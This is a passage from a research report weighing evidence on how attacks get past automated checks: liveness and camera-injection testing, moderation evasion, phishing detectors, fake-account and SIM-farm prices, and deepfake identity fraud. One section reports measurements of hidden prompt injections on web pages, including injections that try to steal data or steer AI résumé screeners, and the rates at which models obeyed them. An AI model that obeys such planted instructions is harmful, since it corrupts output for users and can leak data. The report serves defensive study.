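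Paravision's own results support part of the argument. The company reports no errors of either kind at iBeta's Level 2. At the 1.7% error rate from the government test, we would expect about 13 successful attacks in 750 attempts, so luck alone is very unlikely to explain zero. The two tests used different fakes and conditions, and perhaps different versions of the product.

However, the government test also took place in a test facility, with volunteers and staged attacks. The difference shows that results from one laboratory may not hold in another, as ISO/IEC already warns. Showing that certified products fail against criminals would require records of attacks on those products in use. The published results don't name the vendors, so we can't tell how many of the 14 systems that missed the attack threshold had passed a laboratory test.

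### Testing for camera injection

Standards for camera injection are newer. The European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* in 2024, and it was still the only technical specification in operation in mid-2026, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. A separate European standard for remote identity checks already requires companies to test for injection and document the results. ISO/IEC's international standard, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, was still a working draft, with publication planned for 2027. Work has also begun on a standard for testing deepfake detection.

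iBeta started testing against the European specification in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), another sponsored article, explains the levels. Each attack gets points for the time, expertise and other resources it requires. Level 2 covers attacks with up to about 39 points and Level 3 those with up to about 49. When better tools make an attack easier, its points fall and it can move into a lower level. A product that passed Level 2 in 2026 may therefore never have faced an attack that belongs to Level 2 a year later.

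The laboratory counts an attack as stopped no matter which part of the system stops it. The result is more relevant to a bank than a test of one model, but it may not apply to another bank that uses the same detector with weaker protection around it.

For injection attacks, the number of different methods tested matters more than the number of attempts, because an injection that works once can often work repeatedly. A mask, by contrast, may work once in 50 attempts because the lighting happens to be right. FaceTec (2025), a vendor, reports that its product rejected all 48 injection attacks at one laboratory and more than 40 types of attack at another.

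### What face-swapping tools can do

Verification companies report steep rises in camera injection, but they also sell defences against it. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (January 2026) assessed 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools that its researchers collected from criminal forums, messaging channels and social media between July 2024 and April 2025.

Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools could swap faces in real time, and three of those could also send the result to an identity check as if it came from a camera. Six preserved subtle expressions well, and two had improved methods for blending or handling poor lighting. About 11 were mainly for entertainment and social media. These findings are based on the tools' websites and documentation and, in the report's words, "not on direct empirical testing". Sellers may exaggerate, so the counts reflect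 advertised features, which may not all work.

The eight injection tools cost between nothing and about $3,000. Most had trouble responding in time to random instructions, such as a request to blink. They sometimes got past checks in a web browser but generally failed against apps that verified their own integrity and gave such instructions. The World Economic Forum mentions some testing of these tools but gives no success rates, and it did not test them against every commercial identity check.

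Nobody tested the face-swapping tools, so the report's summary goes beyond the evidence when it says that some of them can already impersonate people convincingly enough to undermine online identity checks. In the detailed findings on injection, the researchers conclude more cautiously that most of the tools could not reliably defeat modern systems. But they stopped collecting tools in April 2025 and expected rapid improvement, so the failures they describe are weak evidence about the tools available at the end of 2026.

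### What a failed attack can establish

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and its cost is a rough estimate of what someone has to spend to exploit it. If an attack fails, the result shows only that those attackers did not succeed with the methods, time and money they had.

More attempts with the same methods do little to fix this. Suppose one in ten of the types of fake an attacker could make would defeat a liveness detector. A laboratory that picked five types at random would miss every effective one 59% of the time, even if it tried each type thousands of times. Real laboratories choose types they expect to work, which improves the odds. But ISO/IEC estimates that known materials alone allow tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint, and warns that error rates for one set of fakes may not apply to another.

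A pass is still useful evidence that a system can resist attackers with limited means. If five types of mask costing up to $300 each all fail to fool it, a fraudster hoping to open an account worth $200 will probably look for a bank that is easier to fool. The result applies only to the version the laboratory tested, because even a slight change to the hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless.

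A test result also holds only until someone shares a better method of attack. In the malware contest, the best defence stopped 77% of the programs when most contestants had to work out their own disguises. The winning attackers then published their method, which had never failed against that detector, so later attackers could start with it.

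## What the records of deployed systems show

Contestants could attack the same detectors for weeks without losing an account, but criminals usually can't, because a company that runs a live system can block the sender as well as the message. Records from live systems show what attackers try when they can be blocked.

### Facebook's four layers

One of the few descriptions of a large platform's defences comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, Facebook's owner. As of 2022, a spammer had to get past four layers:

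1. **Automation:** is a script doing this, or a person?
2. **Access:** did the sender get permission to post honestly, or through a fake account, a hijacked one or a stolen login?
3. **Activity:** does the account behave like a normal user in how fast it acts, what it does and whom it contacts?
4. **Application:** does the content itself break a rule, for example against nudity or hate speech?

Most laboratory attacks on moderation target only the fourth layer, the content classifiers, which Facebook treats as its last line of defence. A bulk spammer whose wording gets past the classifiers can still fail by posting too quickly. If the first three layers work, the classifiers mostly have to catch content from real people breaking the rules on a small scale.

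The layers also share information. If an account looks slightly suspicious but not enough to block, Facebook can let it post but allow fewer posts than usual in a given period.

A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the post, and this makes trial and error much less useful. If a post is blocked both because the account looks fake and because the text resembles known spam, rewording the text solves one problem, but the post still fails, so rewording appears useless. Posting the old text from a better account fails too. The spammer has to change both at once, and will never discover this by testing one change at a time. Evasion was much easier for the loop that rewrote Chinese posts after each refusal, because every refusal was about the wording.

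The description gives no figures for how much each layer stops. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that a complicated system isn't necessarily robust.

### What Roblox users did after a refusal

For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, a more recent study, outside researchers recorded 336 hours of public chat in four popular games and converted the video into about 2.04 million messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had replaced some or all of the text with hash signs in 88,273 of those messages, or 4.3%.

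The researchers used a language model to pick out suspicious stretches of 50 messages, then read 440 of them. They judged 322 harmful, with content that included grooming, threats and bullying. Often no single message looked alarming, and the harm was clear only from the conversation as a whole.

These numbers don't give the share of harmful chat the filter missed. The researchers read only stretches of chat the model had flagged, and in a test on labelled conversations the model missed more than a quarter of the harmful ones. The false positive rate is also unknown, because the hash signs hide what people wrote.

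To study evasion, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users, concentrating on people whose messages Roblox had masked at least seven times. Some users rephrased the blocked text, some spread it over several messages, and some tried variants until one got through. The filter makes this easy because senders see almost at once which words it masked, whereas a Facebook spammer learns far less from a refusal.

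A small number of users sent most of the masked messages, and they kept posting. The researchers infer that Roblox mostly judges each message without considering the sender's record, which would mean it lacks something like Facebook's activity layer. That is plausible, but the recordings can't show whether Roblox suspended these users later. Anyone who gave up after one masked message was also unlikely to be among the 94, so the audit shows how persistent users respond to masking but not how many users persist.

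### A month of uncertain phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for evasion in the logs of a commercial phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to judge whether a page imitates a real company's site. It blocks or allows a page when it is confident, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts.

In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 that involved the 40 most imitated sites. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that might be deliberate disguises. The other 4,500 they reviewed had produced uncertain results for ordinary reasons, such as a logo missing from the detector's training data.

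The disguises were simple. Of the 100 pages, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred its logo, 20 cropped part of the image and 16 left out the name altogether. Some pages combined these changes. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires a gradient. The researchers can't rule out that some of the phishers used gradients, because they can't tell from a finished page how its author chose the changes.

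The study also has a large gap, because pages that the detector confidently approved never entered the sample. For example, if phishers disguise 1,000 pages, the detector might confidently block 900, be unsure about 60 and confidently approve 40. If a better disguise then spreads, the detector might confidently block 540, be unsure about 60 and confidently approve 400. Ten times as many pages would be confidently approved, but the analysts would have the same number of uncertain cases.

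The most sophisticated attacks are the most likely to be missing from these records. An attacker with a copy of the detector could keep adjusting a page until it looked clearly legitimate, whereas one who is guessing is more likely to end up with a page the detector is unsure about. The list of tricks also depends on the detector. This one looks at images, so the pages that confuse it tend to have odd images. A detector that reads a page's code would have produced a different list.

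The logs are therefore good evidence that real phishers use simple disguises, but they only weakly support the claim that phishers use nothing else. They also fit the laboratory finding that a change to a phishing page that takes almost no effort can sharply reduce detection.

### How wording changes after a platform restricts it

When a platform restricts a word, people use it less, whether they stop posting the harmful content or just change the spelling. A count of the word's uses is therefore a poor measure of harm by itself.

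After Instagram stopped returning results for hashtags that promoted eating disorders, users invented misspelled versions. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) claims in the rest of its headline that banning words "makes it worse", and reports that posts under the misspelled hashtags mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

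The comparison doesn't show that the restriction made anyone worse. People who take the trouble to learn a new set of tags are probably the most committed members, and they may have posted the same things under the old tags. Showing that the restriction had an effect would require comparing the same people before and after it.

Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes a later stage, in which users avoided hashtags and other textual clues altogether. A text-only filter or a researcher counting words would find almost nothing.

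Studies of Reddit are more encouraging for moderators. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* (2021) followed users before and after Reddit banned their communities. The most active members tended to post less afterwards. Randomly chosen members often posted as much as before but used less of the group's language. Bans had the largest effect on users of white supremacist and fascist communities and hardly affected users of dark-humour ones. The study also cites earlier work in which many users left Reddit after a ban and those who stayed posted harmful speech less often.

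Some of this improvement could be a change of vocabulary. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) studied a milder measure, in which Reddit puts a community behind a warning and makes it harder to find. The researchers measured racism and misogyny with fixed lists of words, so a user who switched from a listed slur to an unlisted one would appear to have improved. They warn that the communities had probably invented terms that the lists don't contain.

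A fall in total posting is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which words people use. People can still open new accounts or move elsewhere, though the quarantine study found no significant increase in the communities' activity on other websites.

Another approach is to check whether particular posts stay online. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) tracked 65 TikTok posts that disguised hate as an ambiguous meme. After two months 55 (85%) were still up, and after four months 49 (75%) were. Posts that used a sound with openly hateful lyrics disappeared at a similar rate, so the disguise seems to have given little extra protection.

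However, the researchers could only collect posts that were still online. If TikTok removes most open hate within an hour, the sample includes only the open hate that its filter had already missed, and disguise might make a post much more likely to survive that first hour. Users may also have deleted some of the posts themselves.

People can use unusual tags for reasons other than evasion. *From #Dr00gtiktok to #harmreduction* (2025) mapped TikTok hashtags about drugs and found 16 communities that formed around shared themes, with no sign that they had formed to get around moderation. Recovery advocacy made up 33.9% of the content, humour 28.2% and education 13.1%, while 6.5% showed active drug use. The study covers posts that TikTok's algorithm was showing to people, so it would tend to miss drug sellers who were hiding from the algorithm.

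The field studies rarely measure whether readers still understand algospeak, which is wording chosen to avoid automated moderation. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this in the laboratory with 700 examples of Covid-19 misinformation, disguised to five different degrees. Language models filled every role, including that of the readers. Heavier disguise made the examples harder to detect but also harder to understand.

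Real communities can partly escape this trade-off, because members teach each other code words that may mean nothing to strangers. The laboratory result probably applies best to advertisers and scammers, who need strangers to understand them.

### Hidden instructions on web pages

Websites have begun to include instructions for AI systems, usually where human visitors can't see them. To measure how common this is, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then removed tutorials and news articles from the matches.

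There were 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 websites out of 24.8 million. Site operators had written about 80% of the injections into their own sites.

With cases from two other sources, Khodayari and colleagues had 15,387 injections to sort by purpose. Some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
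|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Many of these people were defending their content against AI companies that copy it. The group closest to evading a screening system consisted of 48 injections promoting job candidates to AI systems that read applications. No category covered attempts to pass a fraud or moderation check, although there is one reported case involving advert review.

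To test whether the injections work, the researchers took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 attempts. When they received the page as plain text, small models followed the injection 8% of the time and the other groups of models 2.4% to 3.4% of the time. Across all four formats, the closed commercial models followed it in five of 800 attempts, or 0.6%.

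Plain text was the riskiest format because the conversion kept the hidden words but removed the formatting that could have alerted the models to them.

The low rates for the other formats are partly misleading. When the models received a page's full code, 20% to 26% of attempts ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long. A summariser that fails does little harm, but a screening system still has to handle the page. If it approves pages it can't process, an attacker may be able to get a page approved by making it too long, without using an injection.

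These results look much milder than those of the laboratory attacks on phishing detectors, in which researchers designed the injections to make a phishing page look safe to the model judging it. Most of the injections on the web were generic, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The 0.6% rate therefore applies to injections that a model encounters by chance on the web and doesn't measure what someone could achieve by targeting the model.

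In April 2026, Google published its own search of archived web pages for prompt injection. It matched known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent behind them, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI search results, and requests that AI systems stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and some were plainly experiments.

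Google found 32% more malicious cases of indirect prompt injection in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the rise could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. In the same week, the security company Forcepoint described injections that tried to make AI agents send money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

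Both archive searches began with phrases that researchers already knew, so they would miss an injection in unfamiliar words. They also missed most social media. Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site can show an injection only to AI visitors and give an archive a page without it. Like the phishing logs, the searches are most likely to miss the most careful attackers.

### Fewer fake documents, more deepfakes

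Companies that check identities for banks and other businesses publish yearly counts of the fraud they detect. Two reports from late 2026 show that fraud rates fell while detections of deepfakes (faces that AI has generated or altered) rose. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reports that document fraud fell from 3.1% to 2.5% in a year, while deepfake detections rose by 165%. Biometric Update's *Sumsub finds deepfake attacks rising as identity fraud declines in Europe* reports that the overall fraud rate at Sumsub fell from 2.2% to 1.6%, while detected deepfake fraud rose by 31%.

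The gap between 165% and 31% may be due more to how the figures are counted than to changes in criminal activity. Entrust reports that the number of camera injections rose by 224% while their rate rose by only 40%. If both figures cover the same checks, Entrust must have handled about 2.3 times as many checks as the year before (3.24 divided by 1.40). Deepfake detections per check would then have risen by only about 15%. This estimate is rough, but it shows how much of a large reported increase can come from a vendor's own growth.

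Entrust's figures are also hard to reconcile from year to year. The company counted one deepfake every five minutes in 2024 (Biometric Update, *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes, Entrust report warns*) and one every three minutes in 2026. If the 2026 figure followed a rise of 165%, the 2025 figure must have been about one every eight minutes, a lower rate than in 2024. Yet Entrust reported at the time that deepfaked selfies had risen by 58% in 2025 (Mitchell, 2025, *AI-driven identity fraud rises as deepfakes & injection attacks soar*). The company has probably changed what it counts, or the figures cover different kinds of deepfake.

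A similar doubt applies to the quality of fake documents. Entrust rated 97.8% of them as easy to spot in 2025 but only 59.8% in 2026, while the share rated medium difficulty rose from about 2% to 39%. Given the overall fraud rates, fakes of medium difficulty rose from about 0.06% of all checks to nearly 1%. Forgers may have improved that much in a year, but Entrust may also have started to catch good fakes that it used to approve, or changed how it grades them.

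### Why detected attacks don't reveal successful ones

A vendor can count only the fakes it catches:

*detected fakes = attempts × detection rate*

*successful fakes = attempts × (1 − detection rate)*

Because there are two unknowns and only one measurement, the second line could be almost anything. The table starts with an invented year in which a vendor catches 400 of 1,000 deepfakes, then shows two ways detections could rise by 165%.

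| | Attempts | Detection rate | Detected | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 600 |
| Second year, if attackers are busier | 2,650 | 40% | 1,060 | 1,590 |
| Second year, if the detector is better | 1,178 | 90% | 1,060 | 118 |

The vendor would publish the same headline whether successful deepfakes nearly tripled or fell by 80%. A falling fraud rate is also ambiguous. Entrust treats its lower rate of document fraud as evidence of progress, but the rate would also fall if more forgeries went undetected.

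A vendor's customers aren't a fair sample of the market. Biometric Update's *Entrust: Identity fraud is moving beyond one-time verification* notes that Entrust's figures cover only the checks it processed. A vendor's overall fraud rate depends on its mix of customers, because some types of customer see much more fraud than others. Entrust's rate for cryptocurrency companies was 5.8%. If such companies supplied 20% of a vendor's checks and the rate elsewhere was 1%, the overall rate would be 1.96%. If their share fell to 10%, the overall rate would be 1.48%, about a quarter lower, even if fraudsters did nothing differently.

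Fraudsters also reportedly moved to other platforms when a payment company deployed GAMER, the detector that ignores features at random. A vendor with strong checks could likewise drive them to a competitor's customers. Deepfake detections in Europe rose by 462% at Entrust, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters feed the right face into identity checks through virtual cameras*, and by 41% at Sumsub, which suggests that the two vendors get very different pictures of the market.

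### When the records match the laboratory

Field records match laboratory attacks best when attackers face the same conditions in the live system as in the laboratory. Roblox users see the filter's decision immediately and can try again, and they adapt much as the rewriting programs did. Field records and laboratory results differ most when the experiment supplies something that real attackers lack or don't bother to get, such as a copy of the detector or an injection written for one particular model.

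Such a disagreement may arise because attackers aren't using the method or because the records don't capture it. A company could find out which by inspecting a random sample of the inputs its system approved, but none of these studies did this. If a sample of 3,000 contained no disguised attacks, the company could be 95% confident that the true rate among approved inputs was below about 0.1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 inspections. The reviewers would also have to recognise well-disguised attacks, which is hard with injected video of a real person.

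Testers can measure a live system's detection rate, which vendors' counts leave out, by sending known fakes through it and counting how many it approves. Sony's researchers did this with 44 altered transactions, and six passed without human review. The test measures detection only for the kinds of fakes that the testers thought of.

Records of payment fraud have another check, because customers also dispute payments that no classifier flagged. But nobody complains when a criminal opens an account under an invented name, so a record with few such attacks may mean that few happened or that nearly all of them worked.

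## Market prices and the cost of getting past a check

A successful fraud may never appear in a company's records, but people who sell fake accounts have to advertise, so anyone can look up their prices. If a platform makes fake accounts harder to create, sellers have to spend more on each one and some sellers give up, so the price should rise.

The price of fake accounts can also rise for reasons other than a better defence. A fake account usually needs a phone number, so SIM cards may have become more expensive. Police sometimes seize sellers' equipment, and demand can grow. Buyers should buy fewer accounts if a better defence raised the price, but more if growing demand did. The price alone doesn't distinguish the two, and sellers rarely publish their sales.

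Buyers may also pay much less than the advertised price. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that new owners reuse for deception, found 25,404 social media accounts listed on one marketplace for a total of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed amount averaged about $730. Cheaper accounts may sell more often, which could explain the difference, but asking prices alone don't show what buyers would pay.

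### Researchers who bought fake accounts

Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission (*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, 2013). The median price was 4 cents per account. They then helped Twitter disable 95% of the several million accounts they traced to these sellers.

Prices hardly moved after the suspensions, but 90% of the accounts bought immediately afterwards were already suspended on arrival. If only one account in ten works, a buyer who pays 4 cents per account spends 40 cents for each usable one, so the advertised price alone would not show the effect of the suspensions. Some sellers promised replacements within 48 hours, which would lower the cost per usable account if they kept the promise.

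A follow-up study by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), looked at Google accounts that sellers had verified with a code sent to a phone. According to the researchers' slides, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as others. Sellers then began using free internet phone numbers, and the price of verified Google accounts fell by 30–40% until Google penalised the phone carriers that sellers abused most. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if prices follow the strength of a defence.

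### A daily index of verification prices

Many platforms verify new accounts by text message. To get around this, sellers run SIM farms, racks of SIM cards that can receive codes for thousands of fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

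The researchers identified 17 sellers, focused on the ten with the most web traffic, and used four at a time for the index. A script collects each seller's price and stock for every combination of country and platform. The average gives more weight to prices with more stock available, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

This weighting can move the average even when no seller changes a price. Suppose one seller has 900 verifications at 10 cents and another has 100 at $1, so the average is 19 cents. If the first seller's stock falls to 100, the average jumps to 55 cents. (These numbers are invented.)

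The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only 26 cents in the US, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. The American and British prices are close to the 10 to 25 cents that Thomas and McCoy's team saw advertised more than a decade earlier.

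Price differences between countries are a poor measure of the platforms' defences. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo identification requirements. Comparing platforms within one country avoids this problem. A US number cost about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X, The Jerusalem Post reported, and one of the researchers suggested that WhatsApp may vet accounts more strictly.

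That is plausible, but demand could also explain some of the difference. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, and sellers recover its cost mainly from the platforms that buyers want most. WhatsApp verifications could therefore be expensive even if WhatsApp's checks were no harder to get past than X's.

Sellers also vary in quality. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another. If both charged 10 cents per attempt (an invented price), a successful verification would cost about 48 cents from the first and 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, since platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers.

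### Why prices rose before elections

The Cambridge team also examined prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for platforms such as Facebook and Instagram.

The researchers suggest that people running influence campaigns caused the price increase. Telegram and WhatsApp tie accounts to a visible phone number, so an account posing as a voter needs a local one. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most users noticing where it was registered. The index doesn't record who bought the numbers, and one seller told reporters that its customers include software testers and people protecting their privacy. But if the researchers are right, the price rose because there were more attackers,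 without any improvement in the defences.

### Do stricter platforms have more expensive accounts?

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre, compares account prices with enforcement. In late 2025 the researchers bought fake likes, comments and other engagement for posts they had created, and identified about 30,000 accounts that delivered it. Five weeks later, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of these accounts, compared with 13% in the 2024 test. Account prices had also risen, which the researchers interpret partly as a sign of stronger defences.

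The last column of the table is the price of an account divided by the share of accounts that survived. This assumes that accounts for sale disappear at the same rate as those that delivered the engagement.

| Platform | Price of an account | Removed after five weeks | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | €0.715 | 96% | about €18 |
| Bluesky | €0.116 | 55% | €0.26 |
| Facebook | €0.086 | 39% | €0.14 |
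| TikTok | €0.072 | 4% | €0.08 |
| YouTube | €0.067 | 55% | €0.15 |
| X | €0.013 | 82% | €0.07 |
| Instagram | €0.008 | 22% | €0.01 |

An account on X cost less than a fifth as much as one on TikTok, but X removed so many more accounts that the cost per surviving account was about the same on both. The advertised price mostly reflects how hard an account is to create. Removal hardly matters to a buyer who needs an account for an afternoon, but it does matter to one who needs it for months.

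VKontakte, a Russian social network, had the largest price increase from 2024 to 2025. The lowest price of a text-message verification for VKontakte fell over the same period, so more expensive phone numbers probably don't explain the increase, but stricter enforcement might.

More expensive accounts don't always make manipulation more expensive, though. The price of a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers fell on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. A seller can use the same account for many customers, so a few extra cents per account add little to the price of each like.

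Tech Digest's *Fake social media engagement costs as little as $1.40* (2026) reports that the security company Surfshark found 1,000 fake views cost as little as $1.40, while 1,000 fake comments cost $93 to $287, depending on the platform. Surfshark's security chief says views still count after a platform removes the bots, but comments disappear. Removal may explain only part of the price difference, because someone also has to write the comments.

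### One phone number, several accounts

A platform that requires a phone number may expect a spammer to pay for a new number with every account. However, one number can often verify several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, calculate how much this saves. If a number costs *K* and supports *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, then when the attacker uses every number fully:

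*cost per account = K/m + c*

Without sharing, an account would cost *K* + *c*. If a number costs $1 and supports five accounts, each with 10 cents of other costs, an account costs 30 cents instead of $1.10. Using published verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that ignoring sharing overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

Raising the price of phone numbers is therefore a poorly targeted defence. In this example, adding $1 to the price of a number costs an honest person with one account $1, but the attacker only 20 cents per account. Limiting the number of accounts per phone number would raise the attacker's costs but not the honest person's, though it could inconvenience families who share a phone.

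### When a higher price stops an attack

Whether a price increase deters anyone depends on how much they stand to gain:

*expected profit per account = chance of passing × gain − price*

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Spam account | Fake bank customer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | 50% | 30% |
| Gain if it passes | $0.30 | $2,000 |
| Price | $0.10 | $200 |
| Expected profit | $0.05 | $400 |
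| Expected profit if the price rises by 10 cents | −$0.05 | $399.90 |
| Expected profit if the price doubles | −$0.05 | $200 |

An extra 10 cents per account turns a $500 profit on 10,000 spam accounts into a $500 loss. The spammer will probably stop, or move to a cheaper platform. The bank fraudster would hardly notice the extra 10 cents, because the price would have to triple, to $600, before the fraud stopped being profitable.

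Instead of waiting for fake identities to get more expensive, the bank would do better to improve its checks until fewer than 10% of fake customers pass, or to limit what a new customer can borrow or withdraw. If the most a fraudster could take was $600, the expected gain would be $180, less than the $200 price of the identity.

The formula leaves out the attacker's own time, which was a large part of the effort in the phishing contest. Counting that time would make the spam campaign even less attractive, but an hour's work would make little difference to a fraud with an expected profit of $400.

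### Seizures, a closure and the British ban

In October 2025, European police seized about 1,200 SIM-farm devices and 40,000 SIM cards from a network linked to more than 49 million accounts, according to TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart*. We expect losses like these to raise verification prices, at least for a while, but nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison. Plenty of supply remained. An investigation reported in April 2026 found 94 SIM farms in 17 countries, according to TechRadar's *SIM-Farm-as-a-Service*.

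According to Twoline's *What Happened to SMS-Activate?* (2026), one of the four sellers in the Cambridge study closed without notice in late December 2025. Twoline could not establish the cause. A change in the index around that time might reflect the loss of that seller's prices rather than a change in the market.

Britain has since banned SIM farms. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and the ban was in force by early November, as Jackson (2026) reports in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*. Anyone who possesses or supplies a SIM farm without a legitimate reason faces a fine, which is unlimited in England and Wales.

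The Cambridge researchers had suggested using their index to measure the ban's effect, but no results seem to have appeared in the ban's first few weeks. A fair test would compare British numbers with those of similar countries, because a worldwide price rise would probably have another cause.

The ban could close every SIM farm in Britain with little effect on the price of British numbers if farms abroad can use British SIM cards. Vilnius police's *Vilnius Criminal Police Operation Strikes SIM Box Network* describes suspects who allegedly travelled around Europe to buy SIM cards in bulk for farms in Lithuania. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers by September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

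### Has AI made attacks cheaper?

AI has made some of the materials very cheap. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 could buy thousands of AI-generated images or hundreds of videos. They also built a system that, without human help, wrote posts, illustrated them and published them on every platform in their test. But they didn't measure what the same work would have cost without AI, and a cheap image of a face won't necessarily pass an identity check.

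AI can save people little money when they register fake social media accounts. In the 2014 slides, human workers charged 70 cents to solve 1,000 CAPTCHAs, and 1,000 Yahoo email accounts cost $8. If AI had made both free, it would have saved less than 1 cent per account. An American phone verification still cost about 26 cents in 2025, and AI can't generate the SIM card needed for it.

AI could save more on the work that comes after registration. HUMAN Security (2026) claims that AI-assisted software lets a few people control large numbers of phones, create scam profiles and automate some conversations with victims. Scams would then need fewer staff, but the company, which sells protection against such operations, gives no figures for staff or costs. In the experiment with rewritten Chinese posts, a language model produced disguises that worked, but the study didn't compare the model's cost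 with a human writer's.

There is even less evidence on fake identities. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities (invented people with supporting details) sell for as little as $200. Without an earlier price for the same product, this figure doesn't show that AI made them cheaper.

Forecasts of losses don't measure the cost of getting past a check either. *How to Regulate Deepfake Financial Fraud* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Deloitte projection that AI-driven banking fraud in the US could reach $40 billion by 2027. Losses can grow because criminals attack more people or steal more from each, even if each attack costs them the same.

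A direct test would compare the cost of getting a document or face past the same check before and after a new AI tool appeared. No such comparison seems to exist. The price of a fake alone could be misleading, because checks change too. If AI cut the price of a forged document from $100 to $10 while the share of forgeries that passed fell from 50% to 5%, a buyer would still spend an average of $200 for each one that passed.

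## Case reports and surveys

Market prices show what an attacker can buy, but not whether the purchase got anyone past a check. Police and security companies sometimes describe a single attack in enough detail to show whether it succeeded. Surveys measure how much such attacks worry the people who build or run AI systems.

### A face swap that failed for a second

In August 2026 Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly tried to obtain digital certificates in other people's names. In Spain and other EU countries, people use these certificates to make legally recognised electronic signatures, as SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) explains. A fraudster with a certificate in someone else's name could sign a contract as that person.

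The company that issued the certificates checked applicants by video call. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, the man appeared on the calls with a forged identity card while software changed his face in real time to match the photograph on it. He made 38 attempts, using the identities of more than 30 real people. During one call the software lagged, and for about a second the company's security staff saw his real face.

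Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster's cover* (2026) reports that the investigation began when the company flagged a string of suspicious requests. Police then traced the fraudster's messages and payments to more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered under stolen identities and bought in shops in Murcia. This tracing probably mattered at least as much as the deepfake glitch that Europa Press credits with identifying him, because a glimpse of an unknown face doesn't give the police a name or an address.

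Police have not said how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. The suspect is charged with falsifying official documents, which he could have done even if the company had refused every application. The attempts involved at least 31 identities, so at most seven were repeats, but he may have switched identities either because he had obtained a certificate or because the company had refused him one. We therefore know that someone repeatedly used a face swap in live identity checks, but not whether he ever obtained a certificate that way.

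Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* describes the case as camera injection. That description fits the altered face, since software must have changed the video before the company received it. But the forged card was a presentation attack, because he held it up to a real webcam.

### Genuine documents in the wrong hands

Another Spanish case from the same month used much simpler methods and did succeed. La Voz de Galicia's *Desarticulan una trama con 37 víctimas que suplantaba identidades para hacer apuestas* (2026) describes a gang that allegedly advertised fake jobs and asked applicants for copies of their identity documents and videos of themselves. The gang then broke off contact and used the material to open accounts, including on sports betting sites. Police have identified 37 victims.

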